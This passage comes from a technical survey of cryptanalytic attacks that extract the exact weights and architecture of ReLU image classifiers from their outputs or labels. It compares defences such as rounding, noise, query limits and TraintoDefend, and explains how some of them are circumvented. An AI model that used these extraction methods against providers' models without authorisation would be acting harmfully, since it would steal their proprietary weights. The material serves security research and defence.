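The attacker doesn't know which layer a critical point belongs to, so the attack treats every point as if it came from the target layer and checks whether the results agree. If the target is the first layer, two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to scale, but two critical points of a deeper neuron usually give different weights because different first-layer neurons are active at each point.

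For the previous section's second-layer neuron, whose total is ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 2, the calculation gives weights in the ratio 1:2 at the critical point (1, 0.5) but 0:1 at (−1, 1). The attack therefore keeps results that recur and discards those that appear only once.

The attack needs at least two critical points from every neuron. If a network has N neurons and random lines are equally likely to hit each one, the number of critical points must be well above N log N, which is about 460 for 100 neurons. But in deep networks, some neurons are much harder to hit than others.

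### Merging partial signatures

At any critical point, about half the neurons in the previous layer are typically off. The weights from those neurons have no effect there, so the attack recovers only part of the signature from each point and has to combine results from several.

Suppose a neuron's four incoming weights are 2, 4, −6 and 1. At one critical point the first three source neurons are on, and the attack finds (1, 2, −3, ?). At another the last three are on, and it finds (?, −8, 12, −2). In both results the third weight is −1.5 times the second, which suggests that both points belong to the same neuron. Dividing the second result by −4 gives (?, 2, −3, 0.5), so the merged signature is (1, 2, −3, 0.5), half the true weights. In practice the attack merges two results only if they agree on several weights. One defence, TraintoDefend, interferes with this step by changing how similar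 the neurons' weights are, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes a way around it.

If a weight is still missing, the attack follows the neuron's boundary through the input space until it reaches a point where the source neuron for that weight is active. Any critical point then gives the bias, because the neuron's weighted inputs plus its bias must equal zero there.

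### Why a wrong sign matters

If the unknown multiplier in a signature is negative, the recovered neuron computes ReLU(−z), which equals ReLU(z) − z, so its output is wrong by z. For example, the true neuron outputs 2 and the copy outputs 0 when z is 2, while the true neuron outputs 0 and the copy outputs 3 when z is −3.

In a network with one hidden layer, Daniely and Granot could correct errors in the neurons' signs by adding a linear function of the input to the output. In deeper networks, the attacker needs to know which neurons are on before recovering the next layer. A neuron with the wrong sign is on exactly where the true neuron is off, and one such error typically makes the next layer's signatures wrong.

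For networks that narrow enough from layer to layer, Carlini and colleagues find the signs much as Jagielski and colleagues did. They change one neuron's total input at a time and check which direction affects the output.

For other networks, the attack tries every combination of signs in the layer, testing each on critical points that belong to a single neuron in the next layer. If the combination is right, some choice of incoming weights and bias makes that neuron's total zero at all of these points, and if it is wrong, almost certainly no choice does. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the number of combinations doubles with every neuron added to the layer. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has more than 10⁷⁷.

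### Moving to the next layer

Once the attacker knows the signs, they can calculate the layer's output for any input, up to the order and scale of its neurons. The remaining layers form a network with one fewer hidden layer, so the attacker repeats the procedure on them. The final layer has no activation function, so the attacker can find its weights by solving linear equations.

Rounding errors would soon stop this process if the attack didn't correct them. Second differences subtract outputs that are nearly equal, which leaves errors of around a millionth in the first layer's weights. These grow to about one part in 10,000 in the second layer, which can prevent recovery of the third.

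Carlini and colleagues refine each layer before extracting the next. They use the rough weights to predict where a neuron's critical points should be, which takes no queries, and then search near each prediction for the true point. The neuron's input to its ReLU is exactly zero at every true point, so these points give new equations for its weights that don't depend on measured slopes. This reduces the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵, or from about three parts in 100,000 to three in 100 billion. Sometimes the search finds another neuron's critical point by mistake, so the attack solves the equations with a method that tolerates outliers.

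### How precise the copies were

The table gives the results for six networks. The number 2⁻²⁵ is about 0.00000003.

| Network | Queries | Worst output error | Worst weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | $2^{19.2}$ | $2^{-27.4}$ | $2^{-30.2}$ |
| 784-128-1 | $2^{21.5}$ | $2^{-24.7}$ | $2^{-29.4}$ |
| 10-10-10-1 | $2^{16.0}$ | $2^{-38.0}$ | $2^{-36}$ |
| 10-20-20-1 | $2^{17.1}$ | $2^{-38.7}$ | $2^{-37}$ |
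| 40-20-10-10-1 | $2^{17.8}$ | $2^{-23.4}$ | $2^{-27.1}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | $2^{18.5}$ | $2^{-40.4}$ | $2^{-39.7}$ |

The largest target, a 784-128-1 network trained on MNIST, has about 100,000 parameters. Carlini and colleagues recovered it in under an hour with about 3 million queries. Jagielski and colleagues' attack needed fewer than half as many queries for this network, but its worst weight error was about 0.3, roughly 200 million times larger than Carlini and colleagues' worst error.

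For the 10-10-10-1 network, the new attack used 2¹⁶ queries (about 65,000), a 64th of the 2²² that Rolnick and Körding's algorithm needed.

The 100,000-parameter network had only one hidden layer, which is the easiest kind to extract. The deepest target had three hidden layers, and none of the networks had more than 20 neurons in any layer after the first.

The results affect secure inference, a set of cryptographic techniques that let a customer use a provider's network without either side seeing the other's data. These techniques hide the weights during the calculation, but the customer still receives the output, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that the techniques alone can't keep the weights secret.

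### Finding the signs in polynomial time

In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search through every combination of signs with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

One method, called SOE (for "system of equations"), finds all the signs in a layer together. The attacker makes many small changes to one input. Each change alters neuron k's recovered total by an amount yₖ that the attacker can calculate, and it alters the output by

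$$c_1y_1 + c_2y_2 + \dots + c_dy_d.$$

Here cₖ is neuron k's unknown effect on the output, which is zero if the neuron is off. To solve for every cₖ, the attacker needs as many independent changes as there are neurons in the layer. If a neuron's recovered weights give it a total of 1.5 at this input but its cₖ is zero, the true neuron must be off, so the recovered sign is wrong. Beyond the first few layers, the attacker can rarely make enough independent changes, because neurons that are off block many of them.

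For most layers, the researchers use a method called the neuron wiggle. Starting at a critical point, they make a small change to the input that affects the chosen neuron's total much more than the others'. The neuron switches on and passes the change towards the output in one direction, but stays off and blocks it in the opposite direction. The direction that changes the output more is probably the "on" side. Other neurons can obscure the difference, so they repeated the test at 200 critical points for each neuron.

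The wiggle is less reliable in the last hidden layer, where a neuron with a very small outgoing weight hardly affects the output at any input. For that layer, the attack uses the fact that the same weights connect the neurons to the output at every input. Equations from many inputs therefore share the same unknowns, and solving them together gives all the signs.

The researchers tested their methods on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, whereas the earlier attack would have had to search 2²⁵⁶ combinations in each layer. The experiment recovered only the signs and assumed that the attacker already had every neuron's signature, so it did not extract the whole network from its outputs. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that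 the neuron wiggle found all but ten of the 2,048 signs.

### Extracting deeper networks from start to finish

Finding the signatures of a deep network proved to be the main obstacle. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. After 36 hours they had found only six of the 16 signatures in the fourth layer, even though they assumed perfect knowledge of the first three.

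Liu and colleagues traced the difficulty to two faults in the 2020 method. First, a critical point may not provide enough independent equations. Suppose only two first-layer neurons are active at that point, but three second-layer neurons are. The three second-layer outputs then depend on only two changing numbers, so the attacker can't vary them independently, and the equations for a third-layer neuron's weights have infinitely many solutions.

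Such bottlenecks become more common with depth. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique answer. Liu and colleagues solve this by combining critical points from the same neuron. Each point narrows the weights down to a set of possibilities, and two points often have only one possibility in common, up to scale. This made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable.

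The other fault is in the test that discards points from deeper layers. Two critical points of a deeper neuron can give matching results if the same neurons are on in every layer between the target layer and that neuron. The attack then mistakes the deeper neuron for one in the target layer. To catch these cases, Liu and colleagues check for bends in a boundary that no recovered neuron could cause, as Rolnick and Körding did. They also discard groups of matching points that are unusually small or leave many weights unknown.

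For the signs, they combine SOE with the neuron wiggle. In their tests on the CIFAR-10 network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues had used, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong and the combination got none wrong. They again assumed that the attacker already had the signatures.

Liu and colleagues extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, using only queries and knowledge of the architecture. The network trained on MNIST took about 300 million queries and less than two hours on a desktop processor. The one trained on CIFAR-10 took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours.

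The attack recovered 99.7% of the MNIST network's weights and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's, counting only weights that can affect the output. These percentages overstate how good the copies are. In the MNIST network, 93% of all the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, and the attack found between 85% and 93% of the weights in layers five to eight. The missing weights affect the output for about a quarter of inputs. For the other three-quarters, the copies' outputs were within 0.003% of the original for MNIST and 0.04% for CIFAR-10. The test inputs were random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, not pictures.

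The attack did not fully extract an MNIST network with 16 neurons per layer. It stopped at the seventh hidden layer, where it recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures, and those imprecisely. Liu and colleagues say rounding error is the main remaining limit on complete extraction.

Rounding is an even greater problem when the target uses 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, as many systems do. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) get more precision from each query by reading all of a classifier's outputs. When a neuron switches, the slope of every output changes by the same list of weights, multiplied by a constant that differs for each output. A classifier with ten classes therefore provides ten noisy measurements of the neuron's signature without extra queries. Combining them made the recovered weights more accurate, especially with 32-bit numbers. The experiments measured how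 accurately the method estimates signatures but didn't test whether it can extract a whole network.

### Working from labels alone

If a service returns only a label, the attacker can't measure slopes but can still find where the boundary between two classes lies. In a ReLU network, this decision boundary consists of flat pieces and can bend where a neuron switches on or off. Chen and colleagues published the first label-only extraction attack on ReLU networks in 2024, but it takes exponential time and works only on a limited range of networks. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published an attack that uses the boundary's bends and, they reported, runs in polynomial time.

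In the 2025 attack, the attacker finds a point on the decision boundary by searching between two inputs with different labels, then follows the boundary until it bends. In a network with three inputs, the decision boundary is a surface and a first-layer neuron's boundary is a plane. The surface has a straight crease where it meets the plane. Many planes pass through any one crease, so the attacker needs two different creases from the same neuron to determine its plane. The plane's orientation gives the neuron's weights up to scale. Deeper neurons have bent boundaries, but these are flat when plotted against the inputs to the neuron's layer, which the attacker can calculate using the layers already recovered.

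The polynomial-time claim depends on finding creases for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Ito and colleagues tested this on 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In each layer, they looked for the neurons that were most rarely on or most rarely off. These states became exponentially rarer with depth.

They also found that the share of creases belonging to a neuron is proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs for which the neuron is on. If a neuron is off for only one input in a million, 2p(1 − p) is about two in a million, so the attack will hardly ever find one of its creases.

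An attacker can leave out a neuron that is almost always off with little harm, but leaving out one that is almost always on distorts the signatures in the next layer, which that neuron still feeds. Collecting more creases reduces the distortion only up to a point.

Recovering the exact weights of a neuron that is almost always on may take exponentially many queries, and it is impossible if the neuron never switches off. But an attacker who only wants a working copy of the network doesn't need the exact weights of a neuron that never switches off, because it acts as a fixed linear function whose effect the copy can include in the next layer. Canales-Martínez et al. and Liu et al. had already made this point about attacks that use full outputs.

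Ito and colleagues propose cross-layer extraction for attacks that use only labels. It recovers the effect of neurons that are almost always on from the creases of the next layer. The copy behaves like the original unless one of those neurons switches off. Their evidence against polynomial-time extraction comes from measurements on particular networks, not a proof about all deep networks, but a single such neuron is enough to disrupt the 2025 attack.

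In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same three researchers extracted trained networks completely from labels, which they believe nobody had done before. The 2025 attack found a neuron's sign by following the decision boundary in both directions from a crease and checking on which side a later neuron switched sooner. This took 100 to 1,000 creases per neuron, and its inventors had tested it on trained networks only with access to the networks' internal values.

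The new method compares the tilt of the decision boundary on the two sides of each crease. On the side where the neuron is on, its weights contribute to the tilt, so the angle between the tilt and the neuron's signature varies more from crease to crease. About 50 creases are usually enough to see the difference, and the attacker has often collected them already while looking for signatures. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five, excluding neurons that almost never switch.

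Ito and colleagues then carried out the complete attack on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each copy gave the same label as its target for more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this doesn't measure how often they would agree on real images. The attack still requires a known architecture, fully connected ReLU layers, high-precision arithmetic and the ability to submit any numbers as input.

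*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes it several orders of magnitude faster to work out which creases belong to the same neuron. It also applies the method to a version of LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network) with max-pooling, which Rolnick and Körding's algorithm can't handle.

### Other activation functions

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, also produces sharp bends. It may help an attacker, because a neuron with a negative total still passes on some information. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 2025 label-based attack to Leaky ReLU. In eight runs on the paper's largest artificial test network, the attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. The advantage did not hold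 for every network or layer. The experiment was not a black-box attack, because several steps of the program read the target's gradients, hidden values and true weights.

None of these attacks works on networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Asselineau and colleagues presented a paper on extracting deep networks with "non-linear activations" at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) describes an attack on convolutional networks that does not assume the architecture is known.

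## How attribute prediction and exact extraction differ

The four methods in the table all work from a hidden network's outputs, but they require different prior knowledge and return different kinds of answer. The table draws on experiments by Tramèr and colleagues on equation solving, Oh and colleagues on metamodels, Rolnick and Körding on boundary geometry, and Carlini and colleagues and their successors on cryptanalytic extraction.

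| Method | Assumed known | Output needed | Queries | What it returns | How researchers check it | Largest target shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solving | The model's formula, including its architecture | Probabilities | 41 on average for logistic regression, about 11,000 for a small network | The weights of a logistic regression, or a close copy of a network | Agreement with the target on held-out and random inputs | 2,225 parameters, one hidden layer |
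| Metamodels | The possible values of each attribute, plus many similar networks to train on | Probabilities or a ranking; one label is enough for some designed pictures | 100, or one per attribute | A predicted value for each attribute | Share of correct predictions on networks with known attributes | Digit classifiers with up to about 2 million parameters; ImageNet classifiers (family only) |
| Boundary geometry | Fully connected layers and ReLU | Exact scores | About 4 million for two hidden layers of 10 neurons | Architecture and weights in theory; weights of the first two layers in practice | Comparison with the true weights | First layer of networks with up to four hidden layers |
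| Cryptanalytic extraction | Architecture and activation function | Exact scores, or labels in some later attacks | 65,000 to 930 million | Nearly all the weights that affect the output, up to symmetry | Size of the errors in outputs and weights | Nearly a million parameters in four hidden layers, in tests that used the network's internal values; from queries alone, about 100,000 parameters with one hidden layer, or eight hidden layers of eight neurons |

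These figures come from different networks, so they don't show which method is better. Even among cryptanalytic attacks, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that some reported improvements came from unfair comparisons, such as between networks trained on standard datasets and networks trained on random data. The table leaves out linear-algebra attacks on language models, which worked on far larger networks but recovered only their width and one weight matrix.

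### A guess or a derivation

A metamodel's prediction depends on the networks it was trained on. Two attackers who train metamodels on different collections of networks may reach different conclusions about the same target, even from the same queries and outputs. An exact attack uses only the target's outputs, so attackers who search along different random lines should recover the same weights, apart from the order and scale of the neurons.

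An attacker can also check an extracted copy by sending the target new inputs. If the copy predicts a thousand new outputs to eight decimal places, it is almost certainly right for inputs of that kind. The attacker can't check a predicted optimiser this way, because no query returns the optimiser's name. Even if a metamodel is usually right, the attacker can't tell whether its prediction for a particular target is correct.

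The methods also fail differently. Kennen always returns a value from its list, however unusual the target, whereas an exact attack on an unsuitable target often fails to finish. *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) describes one way this happens. The attack sorts critical points into groups, one for each neuron, and stops when the number of groups equals the known width of the layer. If two neurons are put in the same group, the count stays too low and the attack keeps searching.

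Exact extraction does not directly recover anything about training. A weight of 0.37 could have come from SGD or Adam, and from any part of the dataset. But an exact copy gives the same outputs as the target, so an attacker could run a metamodel's queries on the copy and get the same predictions without querying the target again. The attacker could also train a classifier to infer training information from the weights, as Ateniese and colleagues did with full access to a model.

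Rolnick and Körding treat attribute prediction as a related problem, referring readers to the 2019 chapter by Oh and colleagues for inferring "other properties" of unknown networks. The two problems overlap more than this phrase suggests, since kennen predicts the number of layers and Rolnick and Körding's algorithm can also recover it.

Most exact attacks also need an activation function with a sharp bend, whereas kennen's targets included networks with tanh and ELU. This difference may be shrinking. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither a secret activation function nor a smooth one protects a network effectively.

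### Who supplies the architecture?

Oh and colleagues describe metamodels as complementary to training a substitute, because a metamodel can suggest which architecture to use. A metamodel could also suggest the architecture for exact extraction, since Carlini and colleagues' attack requires knowing it.

In practice, the attacker would still have to find the width of each layer, because kennen doesn't predict it and the extraction attack uses it to determine when it has found every neuron.

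Exact methods can now find much of the architecture themselves. In a fully connected network, the missing information is a list of layer widths, and an attacker can find each width by counting the different neurons in that layer. In a convolutional network, the attacker has to find more, including the size of the filters (kernel size), the number of filters in each layer (output channels), and how far a filter moves between positions (stride). The attacker also needs to know whether the layer adds a border of zeros around its input (padding) and what kind of pooling it uses.

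*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, from September 2026, recovers all of these from vectors that existing attacks calculate. Those attacks treat each position of a filter as a separate neuron. At a neuron's critical point, they solve for its weight on every input pixel, up to an unknown multiplier. Pixels outside the filter have a weight of zero, so the pattern of non-zero weights shows the filter's shape and position.

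### A 2×2 filter on a 3×3 picture

Suppose a layer has one filter, with 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 5 in its bottom row. It moves across a 3×3 picture one pixel at a time, without padding. It fits in four positions, and the attack can recover a set of nine weights for each:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\3&5&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\0&3&5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&2&0\\3&5&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
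\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&2\\0&3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A fully connected neuron would normally have nine non-zero weights, so these arrays indicate a convolutional layer. The non-zero weights form 2×2 squares, so the kernel is 2×2. Neighbouring squares start one pixel apart, so the stride is 1. On a larger picture with a stride of 2, any two squares would start an even number of pixels apart in each direction.

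If the layer had padding, the filter could extend past the edge of the picture. With one row of zeros on each side, the filter's first position would cover only the top-left pixel, and the attack would recover a single weight of 5. Squares with parts missing at the edge therefore reveal padding. On real pictures, the method first measures the kernel size from squares that don't touch the edge, because padding can't cut those off.

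The unknown multiplier changes the size of the weights but not their proportions. Every array from this filter has non-zero weights in the ratio 1:2:3:5, and a second filter would almost certainly have a different ratio. Counting the different ratios gives the number of output channels.

Max-pooling leaves its own pattern. Suppose the layer keeps only the largest of the filter's four results. When the top-left and top-right results tie for largest, the network switches from one to the other and the slope of its output changes. The attack then recovers the difference between the first two arrays:

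$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\3&5&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\0&3&5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-2\\3&2&-5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The non-zero weights now fill a rectangle two pixels high and three wide. Its left column matches the filter's left column, and its right column is the negative of the filter's right column. Only max-pooling produces bends like this. The distance between the two filter positions also gives the size of the pooling window. The furthest-apart positions that tie are one stride apart in each direction, so the window covers two results each way.

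Average pooling produces no bends, because an average is a linear function. The method first recovers the next layer's weights as if there were no pooling. Averaging gives every number in a window the same influence, so the recovered weights come in blocks of equal values, and each block is the size of the window.

Bends from deeper convolutional layers usually involve several filter positions at once, so their non-zero weights cover larger patches. The method removes these bends by checking the shape of each patch and keeping the weights whose proportions recur.

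### How well the convolutional method worked

The researchers combined their method with two existing attacks that recover weights, one from full scores and the other from labels alone. They tested it on two small networks from earlier work, one of them a version of LeNet-5. The method recovered the architecture exactly in every setting, and the recovered weights were as accurate as when the attacker knew the architecture in advance.

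Recovering the architecture also added little to the work of extraction. For the smaller network, extraction from full scores took about 1.5 million queries and 159 seconds. Finding the architecture took about 214,000 of those queries and 17 of those seconds, and recovering the weights would have used the same queries anyway.

Those two networks differ only in their number of output channels. All their convolutional layers use 5×5 filters, a stride of 1, no padding and 2×2 max-pooling. The researchers therefore built a third network whose three convolutional layers had different settings, including 3×3 and 5×5 filters, strides of 1 and 2, and both kinds of pooling. The method recovered all these settings from 700 critical points per layer.

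This is good evidence that the method can handle varied layers, but the third network was tiny, with one, two and three filters in its convolutional layers. The attack still requires ReLU, 64-bit arithmetic and the freedom to submit any numbers as input. It also assumes all the convolutional layers come before the fully connected ones, and its description of a network does not include skip connections, which many modern image classifiers use.

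Kernel size and max-pooling are also the attributes that kennen-io predicts best, using only 100 queries. The exact method needs about 2,000 times as many queries to recover a whole architecture, but it measures the kernel size, whereas kennen only had to distinguish 3×3 from 5×5. An attacker who only wants to know whether a network uses max-pooling would do better with kennen if they have a suitable collection of networks to train it on.

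### Coarser and rounded outputs

If a provider returns a ranking instead of probabilities, most exact attacks can no longer measure the slopes they rely on, but kennen-o loses little accuracy. When its queries are ordinary pictures, kennen-o loses much more accuracy if the provider returns only the top label. Returning only the top label doesn't stop attacks that use designed pictures or exact attacks that follow decision boundaries.

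Rounding is a milder defense because customers still receive scores. In a 2026 MIT course report, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested it against Carlini and colleagues' attack. They rounded each output to a multiple of 2¹⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of bits. The possible output values are about 0.0000000005 apart at 32 bits and about 0.008 apart at 8 bits.

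With 64-bit outputs, the original attack succeeded in eight of nine runs. It failed in all nine at 32 bits, even though rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion on average. The attack compares outputs at points very close together, and rounding erases the tiny differences between those outputs. Rounding the network's weights instead of its outputs protected it much less, because the outputs still had straight stretches and sharp bends.

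Noman and colleagues then changed the attack to use points further apart. Suppose the true slope is 3 and the provider rounds outputs to the nearest 0.01. If two inputs are 0.001 apart, their outputs differ by 0.003, and rounding usually makes them equal, giving an estimated slope of zero. If the inputs are 1 apart, the outputs differ by 3 and rounding changes that difference by at most 0.01, so the estimated slope is between 2.99 and 3.01.

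Both points must lie in the same linear region, or the estimate will mix two slopes. The new attack widens the gap between the points until their outputs differ by at least 64 rounding steps, and checks that the output at the midpoint is close to the average of the two. If the region is too small, the attack accepts fewer steps or tries another location. Coarser rounding requires wider gaps, and eventually the gaps no longer fit inside the regions.

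Noman and colleagues count a run as successful if the copy's average error is less than half the average size of the target's output, a far lower standard than Carlini and colleagues'. By that standard, the new attack on networks with 10 and 20 hidden neurons succeeded in all six runs at 20 bits, five of six at 18 bits, one of six at 16 bits and none at 14 or below. The best copies at 32 bits had errors of about one part in 10,000, while some at 18 bits were off by 30%.

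The safe level of rounding seems to depend on the network. The report recommends 8-bit rounding as safe, which adds about 0.1% average error to the outputs. But in its single run on a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons, the new attack still worked at 8 bits, with an average error of 11%, and failed only at 4 bits. The largest network tested had only about 3,300 parameters.

Oh and colleagues didn't test rounding, but it is unlikely to reduce kennen-o's accuracy much unless it is coarse enough to hide the order of the classes.

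### Noise and limits on queries

A provider could instead add random noise to each output. If the noise is fresh every time and averages zero, the attacker can reduce it by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Noman and colleagues discuss this possibility but don't test it. Averaging is slow because the error falls only with the square root of the number of repeats. Reducing noise from 0.001 to 0.00000001 would require repeating a single query ten billion times.

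Wider gaps between points would reduce the precision the attacker needs, as they do with rounding. An attacker using a metamodel could add similar noise to the outputs of the networks it is trained on, so that it learns which patterns survive the noise. This would work less well the more the noise hides.

Query limits affect exact attacks far more than metamodels. Noman and colleagues suggest combining these limits with rounding, because coarser rounding made their attack use more queries. On a network with 40 hidden neurons, the attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and 47.8 million at 8 bits, where it still failed. A limit of 10,000 queries per customer would stop this attack but not the metamodel kennen-o, which needs only a hundred. Rejecting inputs that don't look like pictures wouldn't affect kennen-o either, because its queries are ordinary pictures.

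### Training a network to resist extraction

Kurian and Aysu's defence, TraintoDefend, changes the network instead of its outputs. During training, it adds a penalty for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2.$$

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the incoming weights of two neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once training ends, the network runs at its normal speed.

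Similar neurons switch on and off together, so the attacker sees their combined effect. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (1, 2) and (1.1, 1.9), and outgoing weights 3 and 2. If both switch between the attacker's two measurements, the slope changes by 3·(1, 2) + 2·(1.1, 1.9) = (5.2, 9.8). The ratio is about 1:1.88, which matches neither neuron.

Kurian and Aysu illustrate this defence with two identical neurons, but it doesn't work in that case. If both have weights (1, 2), the slope changes by 5·(1, 2), and the attacker recovers the correct ratio of 1:2. A copy with one neuron in place of the two will then behave just like the original. The defence therefore needs neurons that are similar but not identical.

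In tests on 13 networks, the existing attack took between 14 minutes and 4 hours without the defence and had not succeeded after 48 hours with it. The defence changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on the seven networks trained on MNIST. The reported parameter counts match the first hidden layer alone, so the extraction times probably cover only that layer. Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough, because the attack needs it to recover the rest.

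They also estimate the chance that a random input falls between the boundaries of the two least similar neurons, where one is on and the other off. For one network, the defence reduced this from 0.74 to 0.0017. But an attacker doesn't need random inputs. After finding a point on one boundary, the attacker can take steps small enough to avoid crossing the other.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, from November 2026, tested whether similar neurons switch together. It examined about 1.6 million small moves around critical points in six protected networks. No move of about 0.00003 or less switched two first-layer neurons at once, but some moves of 0.001 did in every network.

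The defence had instead stopped the attack by causing it to match critical points from different neurons. The attack decides that two critical points belong to the same neuron if enough of their recovered weights agree after rescaling. For a neuron with 784 inputs, ten matching weights are enough, and similar neurons can easily have that many. One false match joins two groups of points, and further matches join more. In the protected network with 64 first-layer neurons, the attack made 50,074 false matches, which together involved every neuron, compared with none in an unprotected network of the same size.

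The researchers' replacement rule, SimBreak, compares all the weights at once. For example, the first three weights in the results (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 9) agree exactly when the second result is halved, so a rule that needed only three matches would join them. SimBreak finds the single multiplier that brings the second list closest to the first, about 0.467, and measures the remaining difference. That difference is about 6% of the first list's magnitude, far more than measurement error would explain, so the results must come from different neurons. SimBreak also checks that the biases agree under the same multiplier, because two neurons can have parallel boundaries in different places.

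With this change, the attack recovered every first-layer signature in all six protected networks, where it had previously recovered none. The largest relative error was about two parts in ten million. The networks had not changed, so their outputs had still contained the information needed to recover the signatures, despite the defence.

However, the tests covered only signature recovery. Kurian and Aysu point out that similar neurons also make signs harder to find, because an input change that affects one neuron tends to affect the others. An attacker can try every combination of signs for up to about ten uncertain neurons, but the search soon becomes impractical beyond that. TraintoDefend might therefore still delay complete extraction, even though it no longer protects the signatures.

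TraintoDefend isn't designed to hide a network's attributes. A provider worried about metamodels could instead choose settings that an attacker is unlikely to have included in the meta-training set, such as a rare activation function, which kennen would then get wrong. This would give other attributes only limited protection, since kennen kept most of its advantage over guessing on networks with unfamiliar settings.
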